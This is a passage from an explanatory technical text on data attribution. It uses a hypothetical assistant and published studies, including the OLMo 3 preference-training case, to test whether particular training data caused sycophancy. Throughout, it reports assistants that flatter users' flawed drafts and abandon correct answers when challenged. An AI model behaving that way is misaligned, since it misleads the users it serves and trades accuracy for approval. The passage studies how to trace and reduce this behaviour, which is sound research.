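Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is closer to what the company needs. They trained a classifier to recognise blonde hair in photographs, where hair colour often correlates with gender. They divided the training into ten stages and scored how much each had taught the classifier to rely on gender. Skipping the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood the classifier gave to the correct gender by 0.113, and skipping the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086. Both changes were in the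 predicted direction, but the researchers did not skip random stages for comparison, and two tests are too few to show that the whole ranking is right.

### Effect size, sign and large removals

An attribution method can have a high LDS and still give the wrong answer about segment 41. LDS depends only on the order of the predictions. If the method predicted changes ten times as large for all four subsets in the earlier example, the LDS would still be 0.8. To check the size of the predictions, the company should plot the measured changes against the predicted ones. If the method is accurate, the points lie near a line with a slope of 1. Ilyas and Engstrom made such plots and found that MAGIC predicted the actual loss well. They had to rescale the predictions of the two older methods to show them on the same graph.

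LDS also does not check whether a single conversation raised or lowered flattery. Suppose the company lowers the score of every conversation by 0.001. Each subset contains 100 conversations, so every predicted change rises by 0.1:

| Subset withheld | Original prediction | New prediction | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| B | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
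| D | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The order is the same, so the LDS is still 0.8. But according to the new scores, withholding any of these subsets would make the assistant more flattering. The error would be visible in a plot, because the points would lie along a line that doesn't pass through the origin. The company could also detect it by withholding subsets of different sizes, because the error would grow with subset size.

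The third gap matters most for a claim about a whole night. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's LDS was close to 1 when they removed 1% of the data but lower when they removed 20%. MAGIC's prediction adds up the effects it calculated for each example with all the other data present, and the sum becomes less accurate as more data are removed together. Lee and colleagues found that the worked examples' average score was close to zero in short windows, but withholding all of them over a longer stretch left the model unable to solve any problems.

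Withholding segment 41 removes all of that night's conversations. Even if MAGIC predicts the effects of random 1% subsets perfectly, the sum of all 10,000 scores may be a poor estimate of the segment's total effect. The company still has to run the branch without the segment to test that estimate.

### The cost of validation

Checking one window takes 48 branches, each of which processes 51,200 blocks. The total, compared with the base run of 91,553 steps and 64 blocks per step, is

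48 × 51,200 / (91,553 × 64) = 2,457,600 / 5,859,392 ≈ 42%

A 100-step window therefore needs almost half as much training as the whole base run, and the four windows together need about 1.7 times as much as the base run.

MAGIC's scores require additional compute. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, scoring one query takes three to five times as much compute as the training itself, so scoring eight queries would take as much compute as 24 to 40 branches. The company can avoid most of this by averaging its measurement over all 500 drafts and treating the average as one query.

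*DATE-LM* argues that LDS already requires hundreds of retrained models and that researchers cannot extend it to much larger language models. To test how well attribution methods select data for early training, the benchmark instead uses 200-step runs that start from a saved checkpoint and train on about 100,000 examples selected by a method. It then compares the resulting models on general language tasks. This takes far fewer runs, but it shows only whether the selected data are useful as a group, so a method could pass even if many of its individual scores were wrong.

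For the company, the amount of training needed depends mostly on the horizon. If it measures flattery at the end of night 41, each branch trains on one night of data, so 48 branches use 48 nights' worth. If it measures at the end of night 60, each branch trains on 20 nights and the total is 960, or 16 times the assistant's entire training so far. The company should start with the short window and only 12 subsets. If the LDS is 0.99, the 95% interval runs from about 0.96 to almost 1, and more branches would add little. If the LDS is 0.5, the interval includes zero, and the company needs more subsets to tell whether the scores are useful.

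The company doesn't need to validate the attribution method if it only wants to know about segment 41. It can test the disputed claim directly with branches, and even five controls and five branches to the end of segment 43 use 25 nights' worth of data. Validation makes sense if the company plans to rely on the method's scores for many other nights.

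## What a short branch shows about a lasting behaviour

Once the company has measured a difference in flattery, it can describe the result in several ways, some of which go far beyond what it tested with the branches. "Learning from night 41 raised flattery by the end of night 43" is a claim about a few training runs, while "The assistant flatters people because of night 41" also covers the 40 nights before it, the 19 nights after it, and anything else that might have taught the same habit. The table orders five claims from weakest to strongest.

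| Claim | What it adds | How it can fail | Runs that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores predict removals in this window | The tested removals resemble the ones the company cares about | The scores work for random 1% subsets but not for a whole night | Random subsets, then larger removals |
| Segment 41 changed flattery at this horizon | The difference comes from this segment's content | Noise, or the loss of any night's data, has the same effect | Several controls, branches and placebo branches |
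| The change persists in today's assistant | Later training did not erase the difference | The effect fades, or later data teach the same thing | The same runs, continued to the end of segment 60 |
| The same data would do this in another run | The effect does not depend on this assistant's history | A model with other earlier training learns something else from the data | The segment added to other runs, at several points |
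| Segment 41 is the origin of the tendency to flatter | Nothing earlier had taught it, and it covers more than one test | The assistant already flattered people before night 41 | Branches from earlier checkpoints, with other tests of flattery |

Branches can show that segment 41 raised flattery even if the attribution method that pointed to it is unreliable.

### Similar data before the checkpoint

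The control and the branch both start from the model at the end of segment 40, so they share everything it has already learned. If users had been rewarding praise since night 30, segment 41 may have added very little flattery, and the branch would show almost no effect. The company would be wrong to conclude that such conversations don't cause flattery. To test whether they do, it would have to restart from the end of segment 29 and withhold them from nights 30 through 41.

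Prior exposure to training data can also distort attribution scores. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee and colleagues scored some windows that started from fully trained 86-million-parameter models. These models had already seen every arithmetic block in the windows, but none of the web text. Web text made up a larger share of the most helpful blocks than in earlier windows, and worked examples made up a smaller share. The researchers attribute this change to the web text being new and do not think worked examples had become less important.

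A behaviour may originate in the training of the base model, the model before any training as an assistant. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in 13 checkpoints from five families of models. Every base model already tended to defer to a claim in the prompt. Base models mostly did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every later checkpoint did. A branch that withholds assistant training could therefore help explain why a model gives in to objections, but it could not show where the deference to claims in the prompt came from.

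### Later data that teach the same thing, and segments that matter together

Suppose segment 44 also rewards praise. The table shows three ways the two segments could combine, with invented flattery rates at the end of segment 60.

| | Train on both | Skip 41 | Skip 44 | Skip both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add up | 19% | 15% | 16% | 12% |
| Either segment is enough | 19% | 19% | 19% | 12% |
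| Both segments are needed | 19% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

If either segment 41 or segment 44 is enough to teach the habit, skipping segment 41 makes no difference by the end, because the branch learns the same habit from segment 44 three nights later. If the company tests the nights one at a time, it might conclude that neither caused the habit, although together they account for 7 percentage points. Measuring the branch at the end of segment 43 would give a hint, because the effect of skipping segment 41 would still be visible then and would disappear after segment 44.

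If both segments are needed, each branch shows an effect of 7 points. Each night then seems to explain the whole rise, and adding the two effects gives 14 points out of a rise of 7. Only the branch that skips both nights can reveal these patterns. The company can summarise the result as

interaction = train on both − skip 41 − skip 44 + skip both

The interaction is 0 when the two segments' effects add up, −7 points when either segment is enough, and +7 points when both are needed. It is calculated from four noisy results, while a single effect is calculated from two. If the noise in the runs is independent, the company needs about twice as many runs of each type to measure the interaction as precisely as a single effect.

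Sixty nights make 1,770 possible pairs, so the company has to choose which combinations to test. One option is to withhold every conversation from nights 41 to 60 in which the user gave a thumbs-up to undeserved praise. If that lowers flattery far more than skipping segment 41 alone, training on the later nights probably also taught the model to flatter.

### Effects that appear after the window closes

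A behaviour can also change too late for a short branch to catch it. In the *MathaMAGICal* windows, the scores could predict how removing 1% of the blocks changed the loss. But training on a full window hardly changed how many test problems the model could solve. The largest change was from 1 to 8 out of 200, and accuracy did not change at all in the 25-step windows. Lee and colleagues explain that the windows capture a fall in loss, while the jump in accuracy comes later.

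The amount of data in a window is also a poor guide to whether the window is long enough. In the original run of the 152-million-parameter model, the score rose from 17 to 89 problems over 604 steps and 38,656 blocks. The window that started at the same point processed more data, 51,200 blocks, but in only 100 steps.

The family-deletion runs started from that same checkpoint but were much longer, and by their end, removing the worked examples had left the model unable to solve any problems. A tester who counted solved problems after 100 steps could have missed almost all of this effect.

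In the flattery case, training on night 41 might raise the log-odds of flattering replies without changing the flattery rate much, and another small increase on night 50 could then change many replies at once. If a branch to the end of segment 43 shows no change in the flattery rate, the company should report that there was no change by that point. If the log-odds did change, the company has good reason to continue both runs.

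### Whether the same data would do this in another run

Scores for individual training examples transferred very poorly between runs in *MathaMAGICal*. Lee and colleagues scored identical blocks in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping constant. The rank correlation between any two windows was between −0.01 and 0.09. Between seeds it was between 0.00 and 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as often as they would by chance. The low overlap shows that the most important blocks changed too, whereas a low rank correlation could come just from reordering the many blocks with small effects.

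A list of the most harmful conversations from night 41 would therefore probably be a poor filter for a new assistant's training data, even if branches had confirmed the scores for the current assistant.

Results were more consistent for whole types of data. When the 152-million-parameter model began to solve test problems, worked examples and primitive facts appeared 2.1 to 2.6 times as often as expected among both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%. This pattern recurred across seeds and settings. It shows which types of data affect the model strongly, but not whether their overall effect is helpful or harmful, because their average scores were small and changed sign between windows.

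Deleting a whole family does show the overall direction. The table gives the change in the number of problems each of four models solved, compared with random removal.

| Model | Worked examples | Primitive facts | Code traces | Verbal procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152M, web text and arithmetic together | −148.0 | −22.0 | −9.0 | −4.3 |
| 86M, reference run | −45.3 | −9.3 | −2.7 | +1.7 |
| 86M, web text first | −129.5 | −16.5 | +5.5 | +11.0 |
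| 86M, code first | −160.5 | −7.0 | −0.5 | +10.0 |

Without worked examples, no model solved any problems. Removing primitive facts lowered the score every time, although the drop in the 86M reference run could be chance. Removing either of the other two families raised the score in some rows and lowered it in others. The effect sizes are hard to compare between rows because the models with random removal solved from 45 to 160.5 problems. All four models also learned the same artificial task.

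#### Different earlier training

The same data can have a much larger effect on one model than on another. Lee and colleagues trained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, neither containing arithmetic. Neither model could solve any of the 200 test problems. They then gave both models the same 800 steps of arithmetic training, after which the code model solved 130 problems and the web-text model solved 26.

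Without the arithmetic phase, one model would therefore solve 130 fewer problems and the other 26 fewer. Each figure is correct for its own model, but a branch from the start of the arithmetic phase could not show that the earlier code caused the difference between them, because its control would have trained on the same code.

The gap between 130 and 26 problems may have been partly a delay. In the deletion experiments, Lee and colleagues trained each model for 600 steps from a checkpoint shortly before its accuracy rose. With random blocks removed, the models solved an average of 160.5 problems after code and 129.5 after web text, a much smaller gap.

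#### Different stages of the same run

The sign of an example's effect can also change within one run, as it did for "dog" and sparrows in the network that learned about animals and plants. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee and colleagues left out "dog" for 100 passes at a time, starting at different points in a run of 10,000 passes, and measured how the loss on "cat" changed. Removing "dog" raised that loss most at about 3,000 passes into training and lowered it most at about 6,000. A test from only one of these starting points would have given the wrong sign for the other.

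The researchers found similar reversals in a 14-million-parameter Pythia language model. They estimated that opening and closing brackets each helped the model predict the other very early in training, but this soon reversed. They also trained a model with extra weight on repeated patterns in text, which sped up the development of the parts that copy such patterns. The extra weight was much more effective when those parts were just starting to form than when it was applied earlier.

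Timing may also affect how much of a segment's effect survives. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* estimates that data from early and late in training affect the final model more than other data do. This estimate comes from attribution scores, so it needs checking against branches.

To claim that conversations like those in segment 41 generally cause flattery, the company should add the conversations to the training data of at least one assistant with a different history, and at more than one point in its training, as well as repeating its own branches with new seeds.

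### A published case of sycophancy

A search of research papers found no case from 2025 or 2026 in which a developer retrained its own model from a checkpoint, leaving out the suspected data, to explain a behaviour such as sycophancy. Developers' posts and system cards may describe one. The closest case is a test by outside researchers, Blank, Ying and colleagues at Stanford and Columbia, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They could run it because the developers of OLMo 3, an open language model, had released its training data and the checkpoints between training stages.

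Each model was asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, and its answers were then challenged in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?". The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during the direct preference optimization (DPO) stage, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

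The dataset had 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, the chosen reply came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected reply from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose between replies from many models. Blank and colleagues restarted from the checkpoint before DPO and trained on different parts of the data.

| Training after the checkpoint | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| All pairs | 32% |
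| Qwen pairs only | 35% |
| Qwen pairs with chosen and rejected swapped | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 pairs only | Less than half the rise from all pairs |

The swapped run used the same text as the run above it, so exposure to that text can't explain the rise. The rise depended on which reply the training favoured. The larger Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and OLMo 3 seems to have learned this difference. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

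The search found no small set of bad examples. Only 11 of the 260,000 pairs contained a factual correction by the user, and none of those showed the model giving in. Filtering out up to 60,000 pairs with an attribution method did not reduce sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that removing 30,000 pairs with another method reduced the behaviour only slightly.

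Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across the data. About 75,000 randomly chosen Qwen pairs were enough to produce the full level of sycophancy, so developers could drop over 70% of the dataset without lowering it, as long as they kept enough Qwen pairs. Training on only the GPT-4.1 pairs, which leaves out about half of the dataset, removed more than half of the rise in sycophancy.

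These runs are good evidence that the DPO stage raised sycophancy in OLMo 3. They also suggest that the effect extends to other models, because training Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model with a different base, on the same dataset more than doubled its rate of sycophancy. The evidence that the increase lasts is weaker. OLMo 3's rate stayed stable through its last stage of training, but measuring how sycophantic the finished model would have been without DPO requires a run that goes straight from the checkpoint before DPO to the last stage. The rate was already 12% before DPO, so DPO was not the only source.

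If segment 41 works the same way, the company may find that the night's data matters as a whole but no single conversation does. It should then examine the rule it uses to turn ratings into training data, because changing that rule could do more than deleting conversations.

### When no earlier checkpoint survives

If the company has no checkpoint from before segment 41, it can still measure how sensitive today's assistant is to the segment by training it further, once on all the data and once without the segment, as Wei and colleagues propose. It needs the run on all the data because most models are still improving when training stops, so further training changes them even if no data is left out.

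Wei and colleagues tested 50 or 100 training examples from each of four tabular datasets, one image dataset and one dataset of film reviews, and averaged the results across 100 seeds. For some datasets, subtracting the result of training on all the data left a bias, so they instead subtracted the average result of all the runs that each left out one example.

They then compared these measurements with faster methods that use gradients. Simple gradient comparisons agreed well with short further training in some cases, but the agreement fell as training continued. Influence functions agreed more steadily, but never as closely as the simple comparisons did at their best. All the methods did worse on images and text than on tables. More seeds improved the agreement, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20.

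These results don't show how much any example contributed to the original training. Both further runs start from a model that has already learned from the item, and leaving the item out now does not undo that. A model with one weight, θ, shows how the item's effect in further training can differ from its original contribution. The weight starts at 0, the disputed item pulls it towards 1, and the learning rate is 0.1.

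- **Large contribution, no sensitivity.** Training moves θ to 1, and no other data affect it. The item's past contribution is 1. In further training its gradient is zero, so θ stays at 1 with or without the item.
- **No lasting contribution, some sensitivity.** Later data pull θ all the way back to 0. The item's contribution to the final model is now zero. But one step of further training with the item moves θ to 0.1, while without it θ stays at 0.

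In the flattery case, the company could learn from further training whether continuing to use the conversations from night 41 would make today's assistant more flattering. That would help it decide what to keep in the training data. But even if the company finds no effect, night 41 may still have made the assistant flattering in the first place.

### What the company can report about segment 41

The company has the checkpoint from the end of segment 40, and it ran the comparison with five seeds to the end of segment 60. Those runs support the next paragraph.

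An attribution method identified night 41 as a likely cause of increased flattery. To test this, we trained five pairs of runs from the checkpoint saved after night 40, using the conversations recorded on later nights. One run in each pair included night 41 and the other skipped it. After night 60, the runs that included night 41 praised flawed drafts without mentioning the flaw in 19.2% of test replies on average, compared with 13.8% for the runs that skipped it. The difference was 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 6.2), and 5.8 points in the pair that used the original data order. Skipping a different night lowered the rate by 0.2 points. We conclude that learning from night 41 made the present assistant more flattering on this test, given the conversations recorded afterwards. We do not know how flattering it would be had it skipped night 41 and then talked to users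 itself. We have not tested which conversations were responsible, whether night 41 had its effect only in combination with other nights, or whether similar data would affect another assistant. The rate was already 12% the night before night 41, so the flattery began earlier.
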